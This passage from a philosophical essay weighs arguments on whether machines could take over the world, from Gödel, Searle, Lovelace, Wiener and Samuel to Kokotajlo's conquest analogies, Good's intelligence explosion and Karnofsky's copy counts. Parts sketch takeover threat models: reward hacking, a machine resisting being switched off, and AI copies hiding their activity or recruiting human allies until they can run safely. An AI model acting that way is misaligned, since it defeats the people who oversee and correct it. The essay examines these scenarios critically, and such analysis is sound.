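3. By Gödel's theorem, F cannot prove its sentence G, and G is true.
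4. The mathematician can see that G is true.
5. So she can do something that F cannot, and F does not capture her mind after all.

The same reasoning would apply to any F, so no computer program could match her.

The standard reply is an objection to step 4. Gödel proved that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove this conditional too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician must also know that F is consistent, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that F cannot prove this if it is consistent. It is not obvious why she should do any better. F would be an enormous list of rules describing her own mathematical thinking, and she could hardly tell by reading it that the rules would never lead to a contradiction. Experts have been wrong about far shorter lists. Gottlob Frege based arithmetic on a handful of axioms that he took to be laws of logic, and in 1902 Bertrand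 Russell showed him that they led to a contradiction.

Before Lucas published, Turing had said that the argument assumes a machine that makes no errors, and that intelligence doesn't require being error-free. *Beyond Turing Machines* (2009) quotes his remark and adds that ordinary computers that can prove an incompleteness theorem and interact with their surroundings could go beyond any machine fully specified in advance. In the simplest case, a program that adds G to F as a new axiom goes beyond F, so people aren't the only ones who can go beyond a given system.

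*Strong Determinism vs. Computability* defends the Gödelian side. It treats an error-prone machine as one that makes random choices, finds that incompleteness applies to it as well, and infers that Turing's objection fails. But Turing never denied that such machines have limits, and Lucas's argument requires that people not have them. The later *Non-computability of human intelligence* (2018) argues without Gödel's theorem that at least some human being cannot be both computable and sound, where being sound means, roughly, asserting nothing false. Most people will find it easier to give up soundness, since human beings do assert false things.

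Even if the Gödelian argument succeeded, it would do little to weaken the takeover argument. Penrose inferred that the physics of the brain includes something no computer can simulate, but human beings would still be physical, and a machine might be able to use the same physics. People also did not come to dominate the planet by recognising that Gödel sentences are true.

### Searle's room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle attacked what he called strong AI, the view that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind" (quoted in *Integral Biomathics*). He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he uses the rules to write answers that a native speaker would find perfectly good, though he understands neither the questions nor the answers. A computer running a program also only follows rules for handling symbols,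 so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

A common reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system may understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and do everything in his head, and would still not understand a word.

The takeover argument does not depend on who is right about Searle's Chinese room, because it requires good answers rather than understanding, and Searle stipulates that the room's answers are perfectly good. If a general asked the room where to send his tanks, its replies would win battles whether or not anything in the room understood them. Searle also thought that brains are machines, so he did not reject the first premise in its physical sense.

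Lack of understanding would affect whether machines could take over the world if it made them fail at tasks. The AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith believe it does. In *Intelligence. And what computers still can't do*, they hold that language models know nothing and only compute the most likely sequence of symbols.

### Minds too complex to model

Landgrebe and Smith make their main case in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, first published in 2022. The publisher says the core argument is unchanged in the revised edition (2025). In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), they restate the argument and describe their position as a version of strict materialism. They therefore accept the first premise in the only sense the takeover argument requires, but dispute the step from what can exist to what people can build.

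A computer runs algorithms, which implement mathematical models. Human intelligence belongs to the human organism in its natural and social environment, a complex system that keeps changing, depends on context and never settles into equilibrium. Mathematics can model such systems only in part and for limited purposes, so no computer will reproduce human intelligence.

The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. Roughly, a process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. The argument uses an example from the physicist Ole Peters in which each round of a game multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal chances. Averaged over many players, the money grows by 5% a round, since ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05. But one win and one loss turn £100 into £90, so a typical player loases about 5% a round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949) and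 ends up with almost nothing.

Machine learning looks for a function f with a small average error on n past examples:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here ℓ measures how far the function's answer to case xᵢ is from the right answer yᵢ. Good results on past cases guarantee good results on new ones only if the new cases come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human conduct and its surroundings never meet this condition.

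Landgrebe and Smith are right that the guarantee no longer holds, but that doesn't make failure certain. In Peters's game, a player who stakes a quarter of his money each round gains 12.5% when he wins and loses 10% when he loses, so one win and one loss leave him 1.25% ahead. A very short program could follow that rule. Landgrebe and Smith fairly warn that such a simple game does not generalise to real complex systems, but if so, it doesn't support their conclusion either.

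Landgrebe and Smith's account of people is a bigger problem for their argument. They say that the human brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and that it is wholly material. So a physical object already does what mathematics supposedly cannot capture, and natural selection produced it without modelling anything. Engineers who train a neural network do not write equations for the task either. Landgrebe and Smith would answer that the trained network is itself a mathematical model, with all the limits of its data. But that leaves open how good a partial model can get. *Why machines do not understand* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2023) compares a machine's partial emulation of a mind to a weather forecast, and forecasts are useful enough for ships to plan their routes by them.

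The same paper claims that machines will never have a will, because nobody can model one mathematically. If true, this would strongly support the vehicle objection. But the argument has the same weakness, since nobody modelled the human will before it evolved.

Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that the book shows at most that the project is practically impossible with current mathematics, and that a machine may not need a perfect model. Smith came close to granting the first point in University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), where he said that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of the calculus, a very demanding condition that still falls short of impossibility. The philosopher Jonathan Simon, in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational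 Dynamical Coupling?*, says that the argument against emulating a brain equivocates between types and tokens. The difficulty of copying one particular brain does not show that it is difficult to make something of the same general kind.

Landgrebe and Smith are right to reject one defense of machine intelligence, which cites the principle that a universal computer can simulate any physical system. They answer that this principle is a conjecture, and that simulating a brain would require the initial state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, which nobody could measure. This is a good objection to building AI by simulating a brain particle by particle, but hardly anyone plans to do that.

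Landgrebe and Smith also criticise the tests that developers use to show progress. OpenAI audited 138 problems from a well-known programming test and found material flaws in 59.4% of them, and some models could reproduce the reference solutions from memory. Landgrebe and Smith concede that bad tests do not prove their thesis, and that models still make measurable progress on tests designed to prevent such memorisation. They predict that machines will fail to cope with tests that use truly new material. The prediction is useful because it could turn out false, but their evidence for it is a 2025 paper about reasoning models, which have changed a great deal since then.

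### If the premise is false

If Descartes was right that an immaterial soul does the reasoning, human control of the planet would show only what a body can do with a soul, so it would not prove that an automaton could take over the world. The vehicle objection would also be stronger, because a human will outside the physical order would be a source of purposes that no machine could share. The computer scientist Arthur Samuel admitted that his own case against independent machines assumes such a will.

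The conclusion could still be true, because machines might do the same work in another way. Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess in 1997 by examining around 200 million positions a second, which no human player does. Any ability Kasparov had that the machine lacked was not enough for him to win. Descartes's older example is a clock, which tells the time better than we do without any of our reason.

But chess and timekeeping are narrow tasks, and chess has fixed rules. Descartes would have said that a thousand clocks, each excellent at one thing, do not amount to reason, and Landgrebe and Smith would say much the same about a thousand chess programs. Someone who rejects the premise therefore needs separate evidence that machines can handle open-ended work such as running a business or a war.

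Machines might not need every human ability to take over the world. NCOR Wiki's *Why Machines* lists the papers from a symposium on the book, including Ragnar Fjelland's "Computers will not acquire general intelligence, but may still rule the world". A machine that cannot hold a good conversation or raise a child might still be better than people at finance, weapons and logistics, and that could be enough.

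## Philosophical argument: whether a machine can do more than was put into it

People who claim that machines have no will usually also argue that whatever a machine does must trace back to the people who designed and programmed it. Ada Lovelace gave the best-known statement of this argument in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine has "no pretensions" to originate anything and that it can do whatever we know how to order it to perform.

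### Turing's answer to Lovelace

Lovelace wrote that the engine can do whatever we know how to order it to do. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, notes that she did not write "only". Her statement leaves open whether the engine can also do other things, while the vehicle objection depends on the stronger claim that it can't. Her remark that the engine originates nothing comes close to that claim, but Turing read it as a fair report of the evidence she had, since nothing known about the engine in her day suggested that it could learn. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that later machines might be able to learn.

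Turing then answered two variants of the objection. The first was that a machine never does anything really new. He replied that nobody can be certain his own original work did not grow out of what he was taught. The second was that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, because people do not see all the consequences of a fact as soon as they learn it. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that returned one sixteen-figure number when given another, and he defied anyone to predict its next output from its earlier ones.

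However, a machine's behaviour matters for takeover only if it is effective as well as unforeseen by its makers. A roulette wheel surprises its players, but this gives it no ability to run the casino.

Turing came closer to this when he proposed building a simple "child" program and teaching it, partly by rewards and punishments. He expected the teacher to be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside the pupil. He also compared an idea put into a machine to a neutron entering an atomic pile. In a small pile the disturbance dies away, but above a critical size it grows until it destroys the pile. He admitted that this was not a convincing argument, and in 1950 he had little else to offer, but ten years later a program had learned to beat the man who wrote it.

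### Wiener's learning machines

Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at MIT and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he attacked the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it, and complained that it had led people to dismiss Butler's warning. He granted that we can probably understand any machine we build sooner or later, but thought that "later" might be too late, just as a driver with good brakes still hits the wall if he reacts too slowly.

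His main evidence was a checkers program by Arthur Samuel of IBM. A program of this kind scores each legal move by adding up weighted features of the resulting position, then plays the move with the highest score. Wiener, in *God and Golem, Inc.*, suggests weights of 9, 4 and 4 for command of the board, mobility and number of pieces. If one move rates 2, 1 and 3 on these features and another rates 3, 1 and 0, the first wins by 34 points to 31.

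A learning program also reviews its past games and changes the weights to fit the games it won. If the weights become 10, 3 and 2, the second move scores higher, 33 to 29. Samuel supplied the features and the rule for changing the weights, but he never told the program to prefer the second move.

Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play such programs could beat the people who had programmed them, and so they "escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. This is an overstatement, because Samuel's program did nothing except play checkers and he could switch it off whenever he liked. He could not fully predict its play, though, since he could easily have beaten it if he had foreseen all its new habits. According to Wiener, Samuel was no expert at the game, and after some practice he could beat his program again.

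Wiener's other examples concern bad orders. The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt making unsalable bottles before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier. The sorcerer's apprentice sets a broom to carrying water and doesn't know the words that stop it. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. A machine that learned strategy from war games might win on points while losing the country. Wiener concluded that if we can't interfere with a machine once it is running, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

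None of these examples requires a will, but the bottle factory is a poor illustration of the danger of speed. A human manager with a production quota could fill the same warehouse, and six months is plenty of time to inspect it. Wiener would answer that the power to stop a machine is useless unless we know when to use it. He compares the owner to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are healthy but who falls over because he cannot feel where his limbs are. The factory owner could solve this problem by checking his stock, but nobody has a comparable remedy for a weapon that acts within seconds.

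The factory also stops by itself when its owner can no longer pay for materials, so it ruins him without taking anything over. The broom comes nearer to a takeover. In a part of Goethe's poem that Wiener leaves out, the boy splits the broom with an axe, and both halves keep fetching water. They are still only carrying out his order, but he can no longer cancel it.

### The intelligent slave

Wiener also compared machines to slaves. A master wants a slave who is both obedient and intelligent enough to help him, but Wiener wrote that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." He thought that in ancient times many clever Greek philosophers must have dominated the less intelligent Romans who owned them.

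The Greek slave had wants of his own before anyone bought him, and the two sides disagree about whether machines have any. The comparison works better as a point about delegation. A master gets little benefit from a clever slave if he dictates every step, and if he stops checking, he will soon be doing what the slave advises. So nobody can make full use of an intelligent servant and still choose all of the servant's steps. This does not show that an intelligent servant must have different goals from his master, and Wiener gives no reason to think so.

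In his later book Wiener worries about nearly the opposite danger, that the machine will be completely subservient. Some powerful men like meek subordinates, and in the machine they find one that never objects, even to a wicked order.

### Samuel's reply

Samuel answered in *Science* in September 1960 that a machine "is not a genie", does not work by magic, and "does not possess a will". Apart from rare malfunctions, he argued, nothing comes out of it that people have not put in. He held that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary intentions that follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer also specified. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the central passage of his reply.

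The remark about genies is a little unfair. One of Wiener's tales does feature a genie who has vowed to kill whoever frees him, but the broom and the monkey's paw have no will of their own. They are dangerous because they do exactly what people ask. Wiener had been making this point for years. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes a draft he wrote for the *New York Times* in 1949, in which he predicted that machines would do what we ask rather than what we ought to ask.

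Samuel also concedes a good deal with the phrase "subsidiary intentions." The taxi fleet in the earlier example acted on one when it stopped serving an unprofitable suburb. This intention followed from the instruction to earn money, but the owner had not chosen it and might not approve.

Samuel then made his position depend on a view about human beings. To believe otherwise, he wrote, is to believe either in magic or that man's will is an illusion and his actions are "as mechanical as the machine's". He evidently expected readers to reject both. The argument seems to be this:

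1. If a machine could have intentions that do not come from its programmer, then either magic is real or human actions are mechanical.
2. Magic is not real.
3. Human actions are not mechanical.
4. Therefore a machine cannot have intentions that do not come from its programmer.

Step 3 is a denial of mechanism, so a mechanist will reject it, and the conclusion does not follow without it. The mechanist can do this without calling the will an illusion, because Huxley's kind of free will, doing as we like, does not exclude machines. Without step 3, Samuel has only a claim about the computers of his day, which was probably true but gives no assurance about later ones.

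### Newell and Simon

The computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon accepted the view that Samuel expected people to find absurd. In the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?*, Burck (1964) reports their argument that man is no more or less determinate than the computer. They held that his genes program him at birth and that his later abilities depend on how he absorbs and uses his experience. They expected that a program would one day let a machine do practically everything a human brain can do.

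Wiener probably leaned toward the same view. During the Second World War he worked on a machine to predict enemy pilots' movements. *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Galison, 1994) describes how Wiener came to see the machine as a model of the pilot's mind, then of the Allied gunner's, and eventually of much of the human mind.

As evidence, Burck describes a program by Geoffrey Clarkson of MIT, who had studied how an investment trust officer picks securities. In several tests, the program predicted the officer's portfolios down to the names of the securities and the numbers of shares. This is impressive, but it covers only one part of one man's life, a job with fairly regular procedures. It shows that some expert judgment follows rules that a program can contain.

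Newell and Simon defined creativity as the production of "effective surprise", including surprise to the creator. They thought a program could achieve this if many people had worked on it separately, it had a rich supply of inputs, and it could modify itself based on experience. Their Logic Theory Program, written with J. C. Shaw, was already a small example. Using methods its programmers had supplied, it found a proof they had not supplied, of a theorem in Russell and Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica*, that was shorter than the one in the book.

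Samuel was not persuaded. He told Burck that machines would one day rewrite their own rules and even design more powerful machines, but only after people had shown them how. He thought that instructing a machine to be intelligent takes a higher order of understanding than the intelligence the machine simulates, so the human originator "will necessarily be on top". His own program poses a problem for this view, because it came to play checkers better than he understood the game, though he did understand how to make it learn. He said it succeeded because its memory, accuracy and speed let it do in seconds an analysis that would take a man years, but Wiener had given that same speed as his reason for worrying.

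Samuel allowed one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that would act independently of its makers. He thought building one was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck adds an estimate that copying the brain would cost over $1 quintillion, even at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection, but the article's own figures of 10 billion cells with an average of 100 connections each give about $10.5 billion.

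### Systems that people train

*Fortune* also described the Perceptron, a machine built by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt and an early relative of current AI systems. Its connections grew stronger automatically when it responded correctly, and it got better at recognising letters and numbers. Current language models also learn by adjusting the strength of their connections, though they are not copies of a brain.

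In outline, engineers begin with a network containing billions of adjustable numbers, or weights, most of them set at random. They give it a piece of text, measure how badly it predicts the next word, and change every weight slightly to reduce the error:

w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

Here L is the error, ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the error changes as the weight w changes, and η is a small number that sets the step size. They repeat this an enormous number of times.

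Turing noticed that it seems paradoxical for a machine to learn, because its rules should already describe everything it will do. He answered that learning changes only the less fundamental rules. Training changes a model's weights but not the formula above, and most of what the finished model can do depends on the weights.

People put into a language model the design of the network, the text, the measure of error and the rule for changing the weights. Samuel put much the same kinds of thing into his program, but he chose its features himself, such as mobility. Anyone could read the program's final weights and see that mobility had come to count for more. A language model develops its own features during training. Researchers can identify some of them, but nobody can read through the weights and say what the model will do.

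An article in The American Scholar argues that a computer still does only "whatever we know how to order it to do", since every program comes down to elementary operations on bits. This is true of the operations, but nobody knows how to write out the steps for translating an arbitrary letter well. Engineers instead know how to order a computer to adjust its weights until it can translate. By Lovelace's wording, a language model therefore does things that we do not know how to order it to perform.

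"Nothing comes out that was not put in" can mean that a machine's behaviour comes only from its design, its inputs and chance. That is still true of trained systems, but a mechanist would say the same of a child. The phrase can also mean that somebody intended whatever comes out, which is false. Millions of people wrote, for their own purposes, the text a language model is trained on, and no one decided what the model would learn from it.

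Samuel could still reply that the trainers chose the measure of success, and that everything the system learns is subsidiary to their choice. But a system may learn something that merely goes together with success in training. In Turing's scheme, a reward makes the machine more likely to repeat whatever led up to it. Suppose the teacher rewards a cleaning robot whenever he sees a clean floor. Sweeping the dirt under the rug earns the same reward as removing it, and takes less work. The teacher meant to give the robot a liking for clean floors, but he rewarded it for floors that looked clean.

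Samuel's exception for malfunctions does not cover this case. Turing distinguished errors of functioning, where a fault makes a machine behave differently from how its designers intended, from errors of conclusion, where a machine that is working properly reaches a wrong answer. The robot has no broken part and followed its learning rule correctly. If we call its behaviour a malfunction only because nobody wanted it, Samuel's principle becomes true by definition and gives no assurance against unwanted behaviour.

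A derived purpose can even work against its source. Turing compared the training of a child machine to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. Human sexual appetites evolved because they led to children, but people now satisfy them while using contraception. The analogy is limited in a way that favours the objector, because a trainer, unlike natural selection, can change his method in response to such a result if he finds out in time and still controls the system.

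### Danger without a will

In the February 1964 U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a reporter asked Wiener whether computers might get the upper hand. He answered that if man is not smarter than the machine, the result will be suicide, not assassination. He said the idea of robots taking over the earth was science fiction, unless people decided to leave everything to "Tin Mike".

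Samuel held a similar view. In comments for the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) accused the later Wiener of "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". But he endorsed Wiener's claim from the early 1950s that the dangers of the machine come from our own stupidities and shortcomings, not from any independent will. Both men blamed people, but Samuel concluded that it was wrong to hold the computer responsible for human failings and that Wiener's fears had been largely unjustified, while Wiener concluded that people should take great care over which purposes they give to machines and whether they can still intervene.

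Robert Fano, who directed a large computer project at MIT, told U.S. News & World Report that a computer is like a knife, which is dangerous in irresponsible hands but which nobody would think of banning. Unlike a knife, however, the bottle factory keeps working after its owner stops attending to it. The owner's good character also seems unlikely to help him if he never learns that the warehouse is full.

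A machine's lack of human motives may make this worse. The psychologist Ulric Neisser pointed out to Burck that people pursue many aims at once, even when they think they are concentrating on one, whereas a computer works only on the problem someone set it. A human manager told to maximise production will probably stop when bottles block the fire exits, because he also cares about his job, his safety and his reputation. Neisser argued that if machines thought as men do, there would be no more reason to fear them than to fear men. Trained systems may fit his description less well than the programs he knew, since they learn from text full of human concerns.

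So a machine can do serious harm while pursuing a derived purpose, without a will of its own. To take over, it would also have to keep going when people tried to stop it. A derived purpose could favour that too, since a factory that is switched off makes no bottles. The factory of 1960 could not act on this fact, because it contained no representation of its owner or of the switch. A machine that could represent both and take them into account in its plans could act on it, and the thesis of instrumental convergence concerns such machines.

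## Theory: what taking over would require

To take over the world, a machine would need the means as well as the desire. The argument from automata is based on human beings as proof that such means exist, so it matters how people came to dominate the planet and whether a machine could do something similar while people tried to stop it.

### How people did it

People with brains much like ours lived for at least 200,000 years before any of them farmed, and for most of that time they were one fairly rare large animal among many. They became dominant as knowledge accumulated, which supports the view that they owe their dominance more to culture than to the individual brain. Nobody planned this, and no individual has ever controlled more than an empire.

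Humans are proof that taking over the world is possible, but they did it as a large population that shared what it learned over thousands of generations. No single human has done it, so the human example doesn't show that one very clever automaton could. The closest match among machines would be a population of copies.

Copies of a machine could share knowledge much faster than people do. The statistician I. J. Good pointed out in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) that human committees have to communicate by speech, which is slow. He thought that if machines were linked closely enough, whether they counted as one machine or several would be a matter of definition. But copies also share blind spots, so a trick that fools one will probably fool them all, whereas a swindler has to start again with each new person.

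The human case is a poor guide to what happens when somebody else is already in charge. The Neanderthals were probably our closest rivals, since they made tools, used fire and had brains as large as ours. They disappeared around 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans' spread across Europe. But nobody knows how much of this was due to competition, climate or their own small numbers, and they were no more in charge than the newcomers were.

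### Small forces that conquered large states

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, argues that a takeover would not require more power than the rest of the world combined. He cites three newcomers who defeated strong incumbents. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with around 500 soldiers, perhaps a thousandth of the number available to the Aztec capital, which fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with fewer than 200 men. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized ports that gave Portugal a hold over much of Indian Ocean trade.

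Kokotajlo doesn't think better weapons alone explain this. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home. The Europeans also had experience of conquest overseas, which their opponents lacked, and they judged well whom to befriend and when they could get away with breaking their word. If a modest lead in weapons and cunning was enough for them, a machine might need only a modest lead too.

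Historians of the conquest would object that about 98% of Cortés's army was native. Many of these soldiers came from peoples such as the Tlaxcalans, who had been fighting the Aztecs for decades. One could as well say that the Tlaxcalans overthrew the Aztecs with Spanish help. Much of the evidence for Spanish cunning also comes from Spaniards. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, describes how their letters and memoirs recast the conquest as a just war and made the native people look childlike. Writers with that purpose would tend to exaggerate how easily they had outwitted everyone.

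Disease is the other objection. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed a large part of the population before the final siege. In Peru, an epidemic, perhaps of smallpox, had apparently killed the previous emperor and led to a civil war between his sons before Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo answers that disease did not help Afonso, and that an empire with only a tenth of its strength left would still have vastly outnumbered the Spaniards. At first he limited his conclusion to times of chaos, but he dropped that limit after reading three long histories. But a country that loses most of its people may lose far more than nine-tenths of its strength, because the survivors no longer have a chain of command.

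Cortés needed allies, but to win them he only had to be useful to people who already hated the Aztecs. A machine could gain power in the same way. Kokotajlo imagines one human faction with AI advisers defeating another, and the advisers ending up as the real rulers. But he chose cases in which the newcomers won. In the 1850s Japan faced Western powers with much better weapons, adopted their technology and stayed independent. Unlike the Aztecs, Japan's leaders knew what the newcomers had done elsewhere.

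### A machine that builds its equal

Machines that outlasted people would have to build their own replacements. A car factory makes things simpler than itself. If every machine were limited in this way, as can seem obvious, the self-repairing machines of George Eliot's narrator would get cruder with each generation until they stopped working.

John von Neumann, in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, introduced himself to a conference as an outsider who could offer only a mathematical approach. He used that approach to show that there is no such law. His design has four parts:

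- The constructor, A, reads a description of any machine and builds that machine from the parts around it.
- The copier, B, makes a second copy of any description without interpreting it.
- The controller, C, makes A and B work in the right order and joins their products together.
- The description is a tape, φ(A+B+C), with instructions for building the other three parts.

C first has A read the tape and build a new A, B and C. C then has B copy the tape, puts the copy into the new machine and releases the machine, which is now complete and can do everything the first can.

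The machine reads its tape to build a new machine and copies the tape so that the new machine can reproduce too. It needs the separate copying step because the tape does not describe itself. If it did, it would have to contain a description of that description, and so on for ever. Von Neumann avoided this by having the copier duplicate the tape without interpreting it. *From Idea to Reality*, another chapter of the history that contains *Babbage Meets Darwin*, calls this double use of the tape the fundamental aspect of the design. Living cells also read their DNA to make proteins and copy it when they divide, though von Neumann worked out his scheme before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

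Offspring can be more complex than their parents. If the tape also describes another device D, each new machine comes with a D. An accidental change in that part of the tape passes to all later generations, and occasionally it will be an improvement. According to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, von Neumann knew that simpler arrangements could copy themselves, and he wanted to find the level of complexity above which machines can also evolve.

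Von Neumann's result shows that the objection that machines cannot reproduce without loss is logically wrong, but it establishes much less about engineering. He first imagined his machine among an unlimited supply of spare parts, then worked the idea out for a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. Neither version includes mining, power generation or competitors. A real machine would have to find or make its parts, which is extremely hard for computer chips.

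### Machines that design better machines

In a talk in Manchester in about 1951, Turing said that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip our feeble powers. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He thought that at some stage we would have to "expect the machines to take control", as in Butler's *Erewhon*. In a 1951 BBC broadcast, he said that even if we could keep machines in their place by turning off the power at strategic moments, we would still feel greatly humbled as a species.

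Turing gave little reason for expecting this to happen quickly. Good, who had worked with him as a codebreaker during the war, gave one in 1962. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine like a baby would then cost many times as much, but going on from there to the baby Newton would cost only a little more. People could teach this machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. In 1965 Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and stated the argument more generally:

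1. Suppose a machine far surpasses every human being at all intellectual work.
2. Designing machines is intellectual work.
3. So the machine could design a better machine than people can, which could design a better one still, and so on.

Good had guessed in 1962 that all this would happen by 1978, and he was badly wrong about the date, even if he was right that it could happen. The words "and so on" also leave out a difficulty. A machine may design a successor that is only slightly better, and may take longer to do it than people took to design the original.

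80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* turns this into a question with a numerical answer. If research effort on AI algorithms doubles while the number of chips stays the same, does the quality of the algorithms at least double?

A simple model shows why the answer matters. Suppose machines do all the research, work faster in proportion to the quality of their algorithms, and reach quality Rʳ after a total amount of research R. Each doubling of quality then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes a year. If r = 1, every later doubling also takes a year, which is fast but steady growth. If r = 2, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings would fit into less than three and a half years, so something outside the model would have to stop the process. If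 r = ½, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, and the fifth takes sixteen years.

In "Against the singularity hypothesis", the philosopher David Thorstad gives three reasons to expect growth in machine intelligence to slow down. The first is that good ideas get harder to find. Researchers who studied Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, found that sustaining it took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. The second is that research goes no faster than its slowest step allows. If machines did nine-tenths of the work instantly, but the remaining tenth was experiments that took as long as ever, research would go only ten times as fast. Finally, Thorstad argues that improvements in hardware add less and less intelligence. Computing power grew exponentially for decades, while the ratings of chess programs rose roughly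 in a straight line.

The figures on Moore's law are weaker evidence for Thorstad than they seem. Over the same period, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times, while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, or just over four doublings. In the model, that puts r well above 1, so progress would have sped up if better chips had supplied the extra researchers. This does not show that r is above 1 for AI algorithms, but it does mean that an explosion can happen even if ideas get harder to find.

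Thorstad's point about slow steps seems much stronger against growth without limit than against a takeover. A takeover requires only that machines become good enough, even if they then stop improving. Research at ten times the usual speed would still fit a decade of progress into a year. The chess chart shows programs improving in a straight line and eventually surpassing every human player.

### How many copies could run

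Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on his blog Cold Takes in 2022, that machines might not need to be more intelligent than people to take over if there were enough of them. Training an AI system takes far more computing than running it, so once a company has trained a system, it can use the same computers to run a great many copies.

The unit here is the FLOP, a single arithmetical operation. Karnofsky assumes a system that can do whatever a person working remotely can do, and supposes that it takes 10³⁰ FLOP to train and 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run. Then

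10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years.

The computing power used to train the system would be enough to run 300 million copies of it for a year. That is over 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and around 6% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky expects the number to rise, because the copies could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to use them more efficiently.

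Both of his inputs look high for current systems, and the errors partly cancel. Outside estimates put the largest training runs of 2025 at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 2,000 times less than he assumed. But a language model needs only about two operations per active weight for each fragment of a word it produces. If it uses 100 billion weights and produces ten fragments a second, which is much faster than people talk, it takes 2 × 10¹² FLOP per second. Dividing as before gives about 8 million years. The real figure would be lower, since computers usually run models less efficiently than they train them.

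Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gets a similar result for the near future in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He writes that the computers used to train a very powerful model could run millions of instances of it, which matches the size of the computer clusters companies expect to have by about 2027. Each instance might work at 10 to 100 times human speed. A million of them would then do the work of 10 to 100 million people, at least on tasks that involved no waiting, though Amodei allows that the physical world or slow software might hold them up.

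The number of copies is easier to defend than the assumption about what each one can do. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, wrote in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that AI agents still lagged behind people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory. Models have improved since then, but a million copies of a model that cannot learn on the job would not be equivalent to a million human workers.

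Karnofsky also stipulates that the copies work together against people, since he wants to know only whether they could win. This assumption matters when he answers the objection that many companies and governments would have AI, so no one side could defeat the rest. He replies that the outcome depends on the total strength of AIs against that of humans. That is true if all the AIs are on one side. If they are divided, people have AI allies too, and the balance of strength is very different.

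Karnofsky suggests that people who find software unthreatening imagine a huge population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. We would certainly worry about them. But they would have their own farms and power stations, while the copies would run on servers in buildings that human beings own and can disconnect. Karnofsky concedes that people could shut down or attack the few places where most of the servers are. He thinks the copies would avoid this by finding human allies, or by hiding what they were doing, until they had somewhere safe to run. He may be right, but he is describing a way this could happen and gives no calculation like the one behind the figure of 300 million.

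### Power, chips and repairs

Cotra has proposed a test under which AI is self-sufficient if machines could go on making more of themselves indefinitely after every human died. To avoid shutting down, they would have to repair power lines, cooling systems and the robots that did the repairs. To grow, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips and put up buildings to house the chips.

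In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots for years, disagree about when this might happen. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years.

Lee's reasons come mostly from watching robots that worked well but spread slowly. Six years earlier, he had seen sidewalk robots deliver lunches on a university campus and expected them to be everywhere soon. They still aren't, though the company behind them is much bigger now. A prototype may cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts. Lee also expects machines to do 99% of many jobs and leave the last 1% to a person who must be on site,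 such as at a mine in Chile or up a telephone pole.

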